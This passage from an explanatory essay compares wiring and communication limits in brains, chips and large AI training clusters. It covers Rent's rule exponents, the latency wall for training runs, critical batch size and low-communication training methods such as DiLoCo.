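The four networks in this comparison were very small. The exponent should approach 1 in a large random network, but randomly rewired versions of these networks had partitioning exponents of only 0.79 to 0.86. The worm's real exponent of 0.77 is barely distinguishable from its random value of 0.79, given errors of about 0.05 in each, so it provides little evidence about whether the worm's wiring has any special order.

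Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues found the same problem in chips. They randomised the links of several circuits while keeping the number of links at each gate the same, and measured the exponents by partitioning. In the 440-gate circuit that Bassett and colleagues had used, randomising raised the exponent by only 3%. In a circuit with 12,732 elements, it raised the exponent by 44%, from 0.62 to about 0.89. Large circuits clearly have more local wiring than random ones, but the difference may not be detectable in small circuits.

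The estimated exponent also depends on the method. For the worm, Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues obtained 0.67 by partitioning, but 0.75 to 0.92 by a method that groups neurons within a set number of steps of one another. At 0.67, the average wire in a solid brain would hardly lengthen as the brain grew, whereas at 0.92 it would become nearly six times as long in a brain with 1,000 times the neurons.

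The human networks have a different weakness. Each element contains millions of neurons, so the exponents describe links between regions and may not apply within them. In the MRI network, the links aren't direct evidence of fibres, since two regions can grow together without being connected by fibres. *The fractal brain*, a 2022 review, describes it as an open challenge to determine whether Rent's rule applies to the mammalian neocortex.

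Better data exist for the fruit fly. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (2020) mapped about 25,000 neurons and applied Rent's rule to the brain's anatomical regions. It measured a region's size by its number of signal-sending sites, and its external connections by the number of neurons with synapses both inside and outside the region. Almost all regions fell within the range for tightly packed electronic systems, which have exponents of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. The ellipsoid body was an exception. It has unusually few external connections for its size, perhaps because many of its neurons connect densely to one another.

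This supports the idea that evolution and engineers arrive at similar wiring, but the test is not very strict. Each region contributes one point, and showing that the points lie in a broad band is easier than showing that blocks of every size in one brain follow the same power law.

The fly result also isn't directly comparable to the worm's, because it counts neurons instead of links. If one axon enters a block and contacts 100 cells there, it counts once in the fly but 100 times in the worm. *Network-driven design principles for neuromorphic systems* (2015), about chips that imitate neurons, recommends counting it once, because an axon can enter a block as a single fibre and branch inside. The choice matters little for ordinary chips, where most gates feed only a few others, but a fly neuron contacts 143 others on average, according to *Physical Design of Biological Systems* (2021), a talk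 Scheffer gave to chip designers. Scheffer concluded that fly brains offer designers no new insight into how to place and divide circuits, because designers already do this in a similar way, as measured by Rent's rule.

### Neural models with too much wiring

Many computer models of the brain have far more long-range wiring than brains could fit. In *On the routing complexity of neural network models* (2009), Partzsch and Schüffny measured the Rent exponents of published models whose simulated neurons send pulses, along with a model of visual recognition. They rebuilt most of the models with about 1,000 neurons and partitioned each network repeatedly.

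Two models of cortical circuits had Rent exponents of 0.97 and 0.98, because they connect neurons at random within each group. The visual model, which is arranged in layers, had an exponent of 0.92. In a model where each neuron contacts a cluster of cells, either around itself or at a set distance, exponents ranged from 0.83 to 0.90. All are well above 0.5 and 0.67, the limits for keeping wires short in two and three dimensions, respectively.

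At 1,000 neurons, this does little harm. But with an exponent of 0.975, growing the network to a million neurons would make its wires 27 times as long on a flat chip and 8 times as long in three dimensions. If the wires also had to fit between the neurons, the three-dimensional network would need about 24 times as much space per neuron. Partzsch and Schüffny note that such models may be adequate at their present size but impossible to scale up in a brain or on a chip.

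Their result is evidence against these models rather than against large brains. Modellers often choose random connections because nobody has measured the real ones, and a real cortex can limit long-range wiring in ways that a random model doesn't. Partzsch and Schüffny suggest that larger brains might also make room for complex wiring by packing neurons less densely. This fits the cell counts in rodents but not in primates.

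### How chips kept growing

Wire length grows more steeply in chips than in brains because a chip's transistors lie in a flat layer. Chip designers have nevertheless increased the number of transistors per chip from thousands to more than 100 billion.

One reason is that the wires don't have to share space with the transistors. Designers run them in metal layers above the silicon, and modern processors have more than a dozen of these layers. With an exponent of 0.75, a circuit 1,000 times as large needs 5.6 times as much wire per gate. If the wires keep the same width and spacing, 5.6 times as many layers could hold all the wire without moving the gates apart. In a brain, the extra axons would push the neurons apart.

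Long wires are also slow. The delay along a plain wire grows as the square of its length, because both its electrical resistance and the charge needed to change its voltage grow with length. Designers therefore insert repeaters, small amplifiers that restore the signal at intervals, so that doubling the length only doubles the delay. The gaps in a myelin sheath have a similar role in an axon. However, repeaters use energy and space, and a signal still can't cross a large, fast chip within one tick of its clock. Designers can store the signal partway and send it on at the next tick, so that several signals travel along the same route at once. This keeps the flow of data high but doesn't make each signal arrive any sooner.

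Since the 2000s, designers have increasingly divided processors into many cores, each of which computes mainly with data stored nearby. A network on the chip carries packets between the cores, letting many messages share the same wires. Greenfield shows that such a network works at large scale only if most messages stay local. In a square grid, the average distance between two cores grows as the square root of their number. If every core communicated equally with every other, a chip with 100 times as many cores would have ten times as much traffic at each junction. If the traffic follows Rent's rule with an exponent of 0.75, the increase is about threefold.

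Whether messages stay local depends on the software. Greenfield analysed programs running on a simulated 32-core chip and found that the traffic of some closely followed Rent's rule. A program called canneal had an exponent of almost 1, meaning its messages were no more likely to go to nearby cores than to distant ones. The returns from enlarging the same hardware can therefore be small for one task and large for another.

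Very large chips are also hard to manufacture, because a single flaw can ruin the whole chip. Many designers now divide a processor into chiplets, smaller chips that sit side by side in one package. Far fewer wires can run between chiplets than within one. One remedy, which Russo discussed in 1972, is to send data between chips in sequence over fewer wires. This requires fewer pins but makes each transfer slower.

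Stacking chips makes their layout more three-dimensional. At a Rent exponent of 0.75, a design with 1,000 times as many elements would have an average wire 5.6 times as long in a flat layout, but only 1.8 times as long in a fully three-dimensional one. Real stacks get only part of this benefit because they have few layers of active circuits. Splitting a design across four layers halves its width. Heat limits taller stacks of processors, since the inner layers are hard to cool. Memory produces less heat, and manufacturers stack it more readily.

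AI processors in use in 2025 and 2026 combine most of these methods. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large chips with a total of 208 billion transistors and places stacks of memory beside them. In 2025, Intel began volume production of chips with power lines on the back of the silicon, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front.

Blackwell also shows how far a large design can depart from Rent's rule. At four transistors per gate, each half has about 26 billion gates. With three wires per gate and an exponent of 0.75, the rule predicts nearly 200 million wires between one half and the rest of the system. Nvidia says the link between the halves can carry 10 terabytes per second, which 80,000 wires could handle at a modest one billion bits per second each. The link can be this narrow because each half has its own cores and memory, so most data can stay within one half.

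## Communication limits in large AI training clusters

Companies train each of the largest AI models on many thousands of chips at once. The chips have to keep exchanging results, so the connections between chips matter as much as the wires inside them.

A language model consists of numbers called parameters, arranged in matrices. The matrices form layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. In training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) at every point in a batch of text, often millions of tokens long. A forward pass produces the predictions. A backward pass then calculates the gradient, which shows how each parameter should change to reduce the errors. The cluster's chips update the parameters and begin the next step with new text. Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication, and most of the chips are graphics processors, or GPUs, which do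 it quickly.

### Splitting one run over many chips

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) uses a detailed model to estimate how large a training run can become before moving data takes longer than the arithmetic. It describes four ways of dividing the work, which large runs combine.

| Method | What each GPU handles | What GPUs exchange | How often |
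|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Part of the batch | Gradients for the parameters | Once per step |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | The output of one group of layers | At each boundary between groups |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of each matrix | Partial results, to add together | After every one or two multiplications |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the "experts", alternative parts of a layer | The data for each token | At almost every layer |

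*Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, an article from the research institute Epoch AI, gives Falcon-180B as an example. The model's developers trained 64 copies of it on different text, divided the layers of each copy into 8 groups, and split the matrices in each group over 8 GPUs, for a total of 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs.

Dividing the layers can leave GPUs idle, because later groups have to wait for earlier ones. Developers therefore cut the batch into small pieces and feed them through one after another. With P groups and m pieces, the idle share of the time is

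(P − 1) / (P − 1 + m).

With 8 groups, GPUs are idle 47% of the time for 8 pieces and 18% for 32. Newer schedules can remove almost all the idle time, but they need about twice as many pieces as groups. Smaller pieces also require each GPU to move more data relative to the arithmetic it does.

### Bandwidth and latency

Halving the dimensions of the matrices in a multiplication cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so smaller multiplications need more data per calculation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. It needs matrices roughly 900 numbers wide to stay busy. Spreading the same work over more GPUs shrinks the matrices each one multiplies, until the GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data.

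Developers can partly overcome this bandwidth limit by buying more GPUs, because each one brings its own memory and links. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilization, the share of the GPUs' peak speed that a training run achieves, then typically falls in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. Eight times as many GPUs would therefore do only 4 to 4.8 times as much work per second.

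Latency sets a stricter limit. Even a tiny message between servers takes about a microsecond. If a training run spends its time waiting for these messages, it gets no more work done with eight times as many GPUs.

*Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) measured the effect of adding hardware while keeping the batch size fixed. Utilization fell from 40% on 2 servers to less than 15% on 32, so sixteen times the hardware gave less than six times the speed. This is slightly worse than the cube-root rule predicts. Utilization also fell by more than 30% in tests with 512 to 2,048 GPUs. However, a fixed batch size is a hard test, because developers who buy more GPUs often train larger models on larger batches.

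### The latency wall

Some parts of training have to happen in sequence. A layer can't start until the previous one has finished, and a training step can't start until the previous step has updated the parameters. If each operation has a minimum delay, a training run with a fixed deadline has a maximum size.

Suppose a model has N parameters and L layers, each batch contains B tokens, and one matrix multiplication takes at least τ seconds, including communication. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph follow the Chinchilla rule, from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), which recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. The run then has 20N/B steps. In their simplified model, each layer has two multiplications in sequence in each direction, so a step takes at least 4Lτ. For a run that lasts t seconds,

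4Lτ × 20N/B ≤ t, which gives N ≤ tB / (80Lτ).

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 120N² in total. The largest possible run is therefore

120 × (tB / 80Lτ)² FLOP.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set τ at 9 microseconds. On an older Nvidia GPU, the A100, they found that even a very small multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and they allow roughly as much again for the network. Epoch AI works through an example with 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and a three-month deadline:

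- Each step contains 480 delays of 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds in total.
- Three months allow about 1.8 billion steps.
- These steps process about 7 quadrillion tokens.
- At 20 tokens per parameter, the model has about 360 trillion parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion.
- The run uses about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

This is the latency wall. Adding GPUs can't move it, because the formula doesn't include the number of GPUs. A larger run can't finish in time, but unlike in models with negative returns, performance doesn't fall beyond the wall.

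Cost would stop developers long before they reached this limit of 2 × 10^31 FLOP. A three-month training run of that size would occupy more than a billion H100s running at top speed. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over $1 trillion at September 2024 rental prices. At those prices, a run at the limit would cost over $20 trillion.

The wall's position is also uncertain, because the formula squares its inputs. Doubling the batch size or the deadline, or halving the number of layers or the delay, quadruples the size of the largest possible run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their estimate accurate to within one or two powers of ten.

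### Where efficiency starts to fall

Bandwidth becomes a problem at a much smaller scale. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated runs of different sizes and searched for the fastest way to divide each one. They looked for the size at which utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For H100s, this happened at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, which would take at least 1.3 million of them three months. The baseline assumptions were:

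- The GPUs sit in servers of eight, with fast NVLink connections inside each server and slower InfiniBand connections between servers.
- The batch has about 4 million tokens in a run the size of GPT-3's, and grows as the sixth root of training compute.
- The number of layers grows roughly as the 0.27 power of the number of parameters.
- No GPU ever fails.

The next table gives the same limit for other hardware. All figures are for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

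| Hardware | Efficient up to (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| A100 | 3 × 10^28 |
| H100 | 2 × 10^28 |
| H100 with a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10^29 |
| H100 with NVLink between all GPUs | 4 × 10^29 |
| H100 with both improvements | 5 × 10^31 |

The newer H100 has a lower limit than the A100 because its arithmetic improved more than its memory and network links. Cutting latency alone raises the limit 5-fold and faster links alone raise it 20-fold, but the two together raise it 2,500-fold. Latency is harder to improve than link speed, and according to Epoch AI, it has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of GPU performance since 2017.

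Nvidia now sells racks in which NVLink connects 72 GPUs instead of 8. This is a step towards the fast-link case in the table, but the fastest links still only connect GPUs within a rack. Newer GPUs also need more data per second because they calculate faster. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that specialized links already available in 2024 could keep training runs efficient up to about 10^30 FLOP.

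### The estimate for 2030

In a separate 2024 analysis, Epoch AI asked how large training runs could become by 2030. It considered latency along with electricity, chip production and data.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
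| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

In its 2030 analysis, Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, limited first by electricity and then by chip production. That is ten times the size at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect H100s to lose efficiency. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the 2030 analysis leaves out the utilization lost to moving data to and from memory, even though Epoch AI expects this loss to matter more than latency on current hardware.

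The two estimates of the latency wall agree well, partly because differences in their assumptions happen to roughly cancel. Epoch AI's estimate allows nine months of training and batches of 60 million tokens, which together would move the wall outward about 2,000-fold. But it also assumes a delay of up to 400 microseconds per layer, compared with 36 in the other estimate, because messages between servers pass through a tree of connections. Its rule for model depth implies almost 700 layers in the largest model, compared with 120. The estimates also aren't independent, since Epoch AI took the multiplication delay and the rule for batch growth from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph.

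### How large can a batch be?

Larger batches are the most promising way past both limits. They reduce the number of steps and give each GPU a bigger block of work. Each batch gives only a noisy estimate of how the parameters should change, and a larger batch makes that estimate more accurate. Beyond the critical batch size, however, the extra accuracy does little to reduce the number of steps.

McCandlish and colleagues (2018) proposed a formula for this, in which

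progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + Bc/B),

where Bc is the critical batch size. A batch of exactly this size achieves half the maximum progress. One four times as large achieves 80%, so four times the text gives only 1.6 times the progress.

The position of the wall therefore depends heavily on how fast Bc grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph base their sixth-root rule on the argument that a better model makes smaller errors, which take more text to detect. They also consider a finding from the Chinese company DeepSeek that batch size can grow roughly as the cube root of compute, which would raise the efficient limit from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. They consider this growth rate rather optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's models trained on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

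Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the critical batch size, Bc, depends mainly on the number of training tokens, D, and grows as D^0.47. *Power Lines* (2025) and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) both give the Zhang formula as Bc = 22.91 × D^0.47, while Epoch AI gives the multiplier as 17.75. Using 17.75, Epoch AI calculates that efficiency would start to fall at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

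For the 7 quadrillion tokens in the latency example, the formula gives batches of 500 to 650 million tokens, over a hundred times the 4 million assumed there. If the number of layers stayed the same, the wall would move outward more than 10,000-fold. However, *Power Lines* notes that the formula came from a model with 302 million parameters, about a millionth as many as the model in the example. Relying on it over such a range would be risky.

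Later experiments broadly support the idea that the critical batch size grows with training data, but they don't settle how far this growth continues. *Power Lines* also found that it follows a power law in the number of tokens. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites work in which larger runs tolerate larger batches mostly because they use more text, not because the models are bigger. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), runs on 10.4 billion tokens performed almost equally well with batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The formula gives a critical batch size of only 0.9 to 1.2 million tokens for that much text, which may be somewhat too low for that training method.

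*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) tracked the critical batch size during the training of two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The critical size was near zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off. Starting with small batches and enlarging them later produced a slightly better 1-billion-parameter model in 43% fewer steps. If very large runs could cut steps by the same proportion, the latency wall would move outward about threefold. But because the critical size levelled off, batches may not be able to keep growing throughout a long run.

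Tests at large scale are expensive. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that the cost of experiments has severely limited research on the related question of which batch size gives the best final model.

Shallower, wider models would also help, because each training step would have fewer delays in sequence and GPUs would work on larger blocks of each matrix. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much this would reduce performance. They derived their own rule for depth from the models Hoffmann and colleagues happened to train, not from a test of which depth works best. Epoch AI's 2030 analysis cites experiments that removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little loss of performance. This suggests that some layers are dispensable, but a model trained without them from the start might not learn as well.

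### Distance inside a large cluster

Message delays already vary greatly within the largest clusters. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the communication system that Meta developed for its Llama 4 models. A cluster of over 100,000 GPUs often needs several buildings. Messages between racks in the same zone take 7 times as long as messages within a rack, those between zones take 15 times as long, and those between buildings take 30 times as long. Longer cables cause some of the increase, and the switches along the way cause much of the rest.

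Developers therefore place the GPUs that exchange data most often close together. Tensor parallelism stays within groups of GPUs with very fast links, while data parallelism can cover longer distances because GPUs can often send gradients while they continue computing. As with the processor cores on a single chip, most traffic has to stay local.

The long links are still becoming more important. In Meta's Llama 3 network, the connections between zones could carry only a seventh of the traffic that the GPUs beneath them could send. Meta's newer network raises this to more than a third, both between zones and between buildings.

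Si and colleagues' software shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12%. In the runs with the largest gain, communication and its side effects must have taken up at least 12% of each step beforehand. The software recovered that time without changing the distances.

### Training across several sites

Data parallelism can work even between cities. In its 2030 analysis, Epoch AI considers data centres around the United States connected by an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around the loop, and combining the gradients requires two trips, or 110 milliseconds per step. A 300-day run could then have about 240 million steps. With 60 million tokens per batch, it could use about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, so latency would not be the main obstacle.

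That conclusion depends on the large batch. With the 4-million-token batch from the earlier latency example, the same loop would allow only about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, because the limit is proportional to the square of the batch size.

If each site had only one network switch, bandwidth would be a tighter constraint. A current switch would need about 5 seconds per step to exchange the gradients of a model with 16 trillion parameters, which would limit a run to about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI expects that many better switches in parallel could raise this limit to between 3 × 10^29 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP by 2030. Google has already trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centres, though it hasn't disclosed how far apart they were.

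### Synchronizing less often

A family of methods called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, reduces the traffic between sites. Several groups of chips, called learners, each train a copy of the model on different text. After a set number of steps, H, an additional optimization step combines the changes in their parameters into a new shared model, and the learners continue from there. Total traffic between learners falls by a factor of H.

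The original DiLoCo sends all the parameters at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends different parts of the model at different times, which spreads the traffic more evenly, and the learners can keep training while the data travels.

Both versions make fast learners wait for slow or broken ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, removes this requirement. A central program collects updates from a minimum number of learners, gives more weight to learners that have processed more text, and goes ahead without the rest. A learner that falls behind receives the missed updates later.

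The benefit grows with the number of chips because failures become more frequent. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 150,000 has a failure every 3.5 minutes, and one of 2.4 million has a failure every 13 seconds. Google's team simulated how much useful work such clusters would do. The table converts their percentages into the equivalent number of chips that never fail. In the single group, the whole cluster pauses to reorganize after a failure, and training can then continue on fewer chips.

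| Chips | Useful equivalent, one group | Useful equivalent, 16 learners |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 132,000 | 149,000 |
| 600,000 | 414,000 | 576,000 |
| 2,400,000 | 960,000 | 2,064,000 |

Using 16 times as many chips gives about 7 times as much useful work if the chips run as one group, but 14 times as much if they are split among 16 learners. These figures measure completed work, not how much the model learns from it. The team reports that models trained with separate learners performed about as well as conventionally trained ones, but its real experiments used only thousands of chips.

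Other evidence on quality is encouraging but limited. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a Decoupled DiLoCo run that trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, using 236 times less bandwidth than conventional training. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, so sending one copy of the model at 16 bits per parameter would take 38 to 96 seconds, far too long to do at every step. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that models trained with DiLoCo on up to eight learners have predicted text as well as conventionally trained ones, but that researchers have rarely tested the models on practical tasks after further training. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) claims to cut DiLoCo's traffic by a further factor of up to 16.

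These methods make distance between sites much less important, but they don't shorten a training step, because each learner's data still has to pass through all the layers in sequence. DiLoCo could move the latency wall only by letting more text contribute to training at the same time. If eight learners made as much progress per step as one learner using a batch eight times as large, with no loss of efficiency, the largest possible run would be 64 times as large. Whether they can is much the same question as how large batches can grow.

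### Reinforcement learning

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Separate groups of chips can generate these attempts without exchanging gradients. Each group needs updated parameters from time to time and sends back mostly text, which takes up far less space than gradients.

If most of the computing goes into generating attempts, only a small part of the system needs fast connections. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Epoch AI's 2030 analysis estimates that generating its games took roughly 100 times as much compute as training its neural network.

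Sequential delays remain, because a language model writes an attempt one token at a time. At 100 tokens per second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes about 17 minutes. If every update had to wait for such attempts by the latest version of the model, a three-month run could include only about 7,800 updates. Developers can overlap the work by training the model on attempts from slightly older versions, but those attempts match the current model less closely.

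### How close are current runs?

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would reach about 10^27 FLOP in 2026. This is a twentieth of the size at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect H100s to lose efficiency, and a 20,000th of the latency wall.

These figures for 2026 are only an extrapolation, because the companies behind the leading closed models rarely publish their training compute. If growth has continued at that rate, training runs could reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP around 2028 and would hit the latency wall several years later.

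### Where the likeness to brains ends

Training clusters face some of the same physical constraints as large brains. Signals take longer to travel between distant parts, and some computations must happen in sequence. Both systems also combine dense local connections with fewer long ones. A cluster's limited bandwidth resembles a brain's limited space for axons, since both systems require more long-range communication than their connections can easily carry.

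But the latency wall limits how much training a developer can finish before a deadline, not how well or how fast the finished model works. A developer who can wait six months instead of three can train a model with twice as many parameters. An animal can't solve its problem by waiting longer, because the longer delays in a larger brain slow every response that depends on distant regions.

Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s. At 8 bits per parameter, its 405 gigabytes fit in the memory of one server with eight H100s. The model with 400 trillion parameters at the latency wall would fit in the memory of about 5,000 H100s, but training it in three months would take more than a billion. A brain has to learn and respond with the same tissue, so its signals cross the same distances in both cases.

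## Which limits are biological and which are general

Computer clusters used to train AI models also run into delays and crowded links, so some of the arguments about large brains must depend on properties that any network has, and others on properties of nerve cells. The table sorts their main assumptions into these two groups.

| Assumption | A fact about | Arguments that need it | True of digital hardware? |
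|---|---|---|---|
| Signals are slow, and faster ones need thicker fibres | Evolved brains | Ringo and co-authors on the hemispheres; Cochrane and colleagues on the best brain size | No |
| Each neuron needs an axon of its own | Evolved brains | Wen and Chklovskii's minimum delay; Murre and Sturdy's volumes | No |
| The cortex keeps growing along the primate trend | Evolved brains | Hofman's peak and ceiling | No |
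| Signals have a top speed | Any physical network | All arguments about delay | Yes |
| Wires take up space | Any physical network | All arguments about wiring, including those from Rent's rule | Yes |
| Many steps must run in sequence, each waiting for distant parts | The task | Repeated crossings between the hemispheres; the latency wall in AI training | For some tasks |

Most of the models combine several of these assumptions. Wen and Chklovskii's minimum delay, for example, changes in size but not in form if glass fibres replace the axons. N units with one long fibre each, of diameter D, still fill a cube about D√N wide. But the speed of light in glass, about 200,000 km/s, doesn't depend on the fibre's thickness, so

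delay ≈ D√N / (speed of light in glass).

Ordinary optical fibre is an eighth of a millimetre thick. A network of 10 billion units wired with it would need a cube 12.5 m wide, which light crosses in about 60 nanoseconds. The minimum delay for 10 billion neurons was 20 milliseconds, more than 300,000 times as long. In this model, the length of the delay depends on biology, but geometry makes it grow as the square root of N in both cases.

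### Old parts and new designs

In *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011), the science journalist Douglas Fox argues that human intelligence may be close to a physical limit. A brain could improve by growing, adding long-range links, speeding up its signals or packing its neurons more tightly, but each change has a drawback. Doubling an axon's width, for example, doubles its energy use and makes signals only about 40% faster, as the square-root rule for bare axons predicts.

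Tighter packing would require thinner axons, but axons can only be so thin. An axon transmits a pulse by opening ion channels, and heat makes single channels open at random. One random opening has little effect in a thick axon. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, because a single channel can then set off a false pulse. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

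This limits how many neurons fit into a given volume, but not how large the volume can be. Laughlin doubts that brain function has a hard limit like the speed of light, and expects diminishing returns instead.

Transistors have a similar problem. Fox expected them to become unpredictable at about 10 nanometres, where one boron atom more or less would change their behaviour. He thought engineers might avoid this with new designs, and chipmakers have since changed the transistor's shape so that the part that switches needs little or no boron. Evolution can't switch to a new design in this way, because it has to modify cells that already work.

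Even among mammals, the limits depend on the design of the cells. According to Fox, a rodent brain with 100 billion neurons would weigh 45 kg, while a human brain with that many weighs 1.4 kg.

### Crossing time and step time

A signal in optical fibre travels about 20 million times as fast as one in an axon that conducts at 10 m/s. But digital parts also work much faster than neurons, so they can complete many steps while they wait. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, compares the two with the ratio

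S = length / (signal speed × time for one step),

which is the number of steps a part can complete while a signal crosses the system. He puts S at about 1 for the human brain and between 0.001 and 0.01 for the microprocessors of 1999. He also gives the Internet a value of about 3, but that works only if a step takes about a millisecond, as in a neuron. Measured in processor cycles, the Internet's ratio would be in the millions.

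The next table is calculated from round numbers and leaves out delays in switches and software. The brain's speed and step time come from Cochrane and colleagues. These values give a ratio of 5 rather than Sandberg's 1 because Sandberg assumes faster axons and shorter steps. The digital systems use a 2 GHz clock, except for Zeus in the last row. Zeus is Sandberg's imaginary planet-sized computer, in which one step takes a picosecond, a trillionth of a second. The final column shows how long the same number of steps would take at the brain's 2 milliseconds each.

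| System | Width | Signal speed | Crossing time | One step | Steps per crossing | Same steps at brain speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10 cm | 10 m/s | 10 ms | 2 ms | 5 | 10 ms |
| Large chip | 3 cm | 30,000 km/s | 1 ns | 0.5 ns | 2 | 4 ms |
| Cluster with optical fibre | 1 km | 200,000 km/s | 5 µs | 0.5 ns | 10,000 | 20 seconds |
| Fibre network | 2,000 km | 200,000 km/s | 10 ms | 0.5 ns | 20 million | 11 hours |
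| Zeus | 18,000 km | 300,000 km/s | 60 ms | 1 ps | 60 billion | 3.8 years |

A signal crosses the cluster in 1/2,000 of the time it takes to cross the brain, although the cluster is 10,000 times as wide. A fibre network could be 2,000 km wide and still match the brain's crossing time of 10 milliseconds, but its processors would go through 20 million clock cycles during each crossing.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom emphasises the absolute comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reproduced on AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He asks how large a system can be if a message must travel between any two parts and back in less than 10 milliseconds. A system with axons that conduct at 120 m/s could occupy about 0.11 cubic metres, the volume of 80 human brains, while an electronic system could occupy about 6 × 10^17 cubic metres, the volume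 of a dwarf planet.

The 10-millisecond deadline is arbitrary, and real brains don't meet it. At a more typical signal speed of 10 m/s, the largest sphere that could meet it would have a volume of 65 cubic centimetres, less than a twentieth of a human brain. People evidently think without signals making such fast round trips between all parts of their brains.

The maximum size of a digital system is also far smaller than a dwarf planet if the deadline is a number of steps rather than a fixed time. Bostrom puts a neuron's peak rate at about 200 pulses per second and a processor's at about 2 billion cycles. Ten milliseconds is then two steps for a neuron but 20 million for a processor. If the processor also had to receive a reply within two steps, its system could be only about 10 cm wide, with a volume of 0.6 litres. Faster signals therefore let digital hardware be much larger than a brain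 when the deadline is a fixed time, but because its steps are also faster, its size is at least as tightly limited when the deadline is a number of steps.

This relative limit will tighten if steps become shorter. Sandberg (2018) writes that computing power appears to be far from any fundamental limit, while communication speed has already reached its limit. Light in glass travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so better fibres could cut the crossing time by at most a third.

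However, clock cycles are an unfavorable unit for measuring delay in AI. One matrix multiplication takes many cycles of local work, and even a very small one takes about 4.5 microseconds on an A100. A signal crosses the 1 km cluster in about the time of one such multiplication, which is equivalent to 10,000 clock cycles. A system can therefore reduce its relative delay by doing more work between messages, if the task can be divided into large enough pieces.

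### Sharing wires and copying weights

An axon can branch to reach thousands of cells, but it carries only its own neuron's pulses. A pulse has no address, so the fibre it travels along alone determines its source and destination. Digital messages can carry addresses, so millions of different pairs of senders and receivers can take turns using one fibre.

The corpus callosum shows how much space this could save. On the earlier estimate, it contains 320 to 480 million axons. If each carries 100 bits per second, as Cochrane and colleagues assume, together they carry at most 48 gigabits per second. A single 400-gigabit-per-second network link, a common speed in AI clusters, could carry eight times that much. One link would be enough even if addresses tripled the traffic.

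Sharing links replaces part of the limit on space with a limit on bandwidth. Messages queue when too many arrive at once, and the switches that direct them add delay. But switches can also send messages around a busy or broken link almost immediately, while brains take much longer to rewire. Bostrom notes that much of the brain's architecture is fixed from birth, although individual synapses can change over days.

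If every long-range link needed its own channel, even a very advanced computer would consist mostly of wire. Sandberg gives each of Zeus's nodes about 100 links, 1% of them long-range, and each long-range link has its own channel a tenth of a micrometre wide. These channels take up about 2,200 times as much volume as the nodes, so the nodes form a shell only 1,350 m thick around an interior full of wiring, much like a cortex around white matter. If 1,000 links could share each channel, the channels would need only 2.2 times as much volume as the nodes, and nodes could fill almost a third of the sphere.

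If long channels fill most of the volume in Sandberg's design, a sphere twice as wide has eight times the volume but room for only four times as many nodes. Volume then grows as the 1.5 power of the number of nodes, the same power that Herculano-Houzel's counts give for rodent brains.

Developers can also copy a trained model's parameters, or weights. A 400-gigabit-per-second link can transfer all 405 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B in about 8 seconds. The new copy can work without a fast connection to the original, so the distance between them hardly matters. With twice as many chips, a company can run twice as many copies on separate tasks. People can't transfer skills this way, so each person has to learn them individually.

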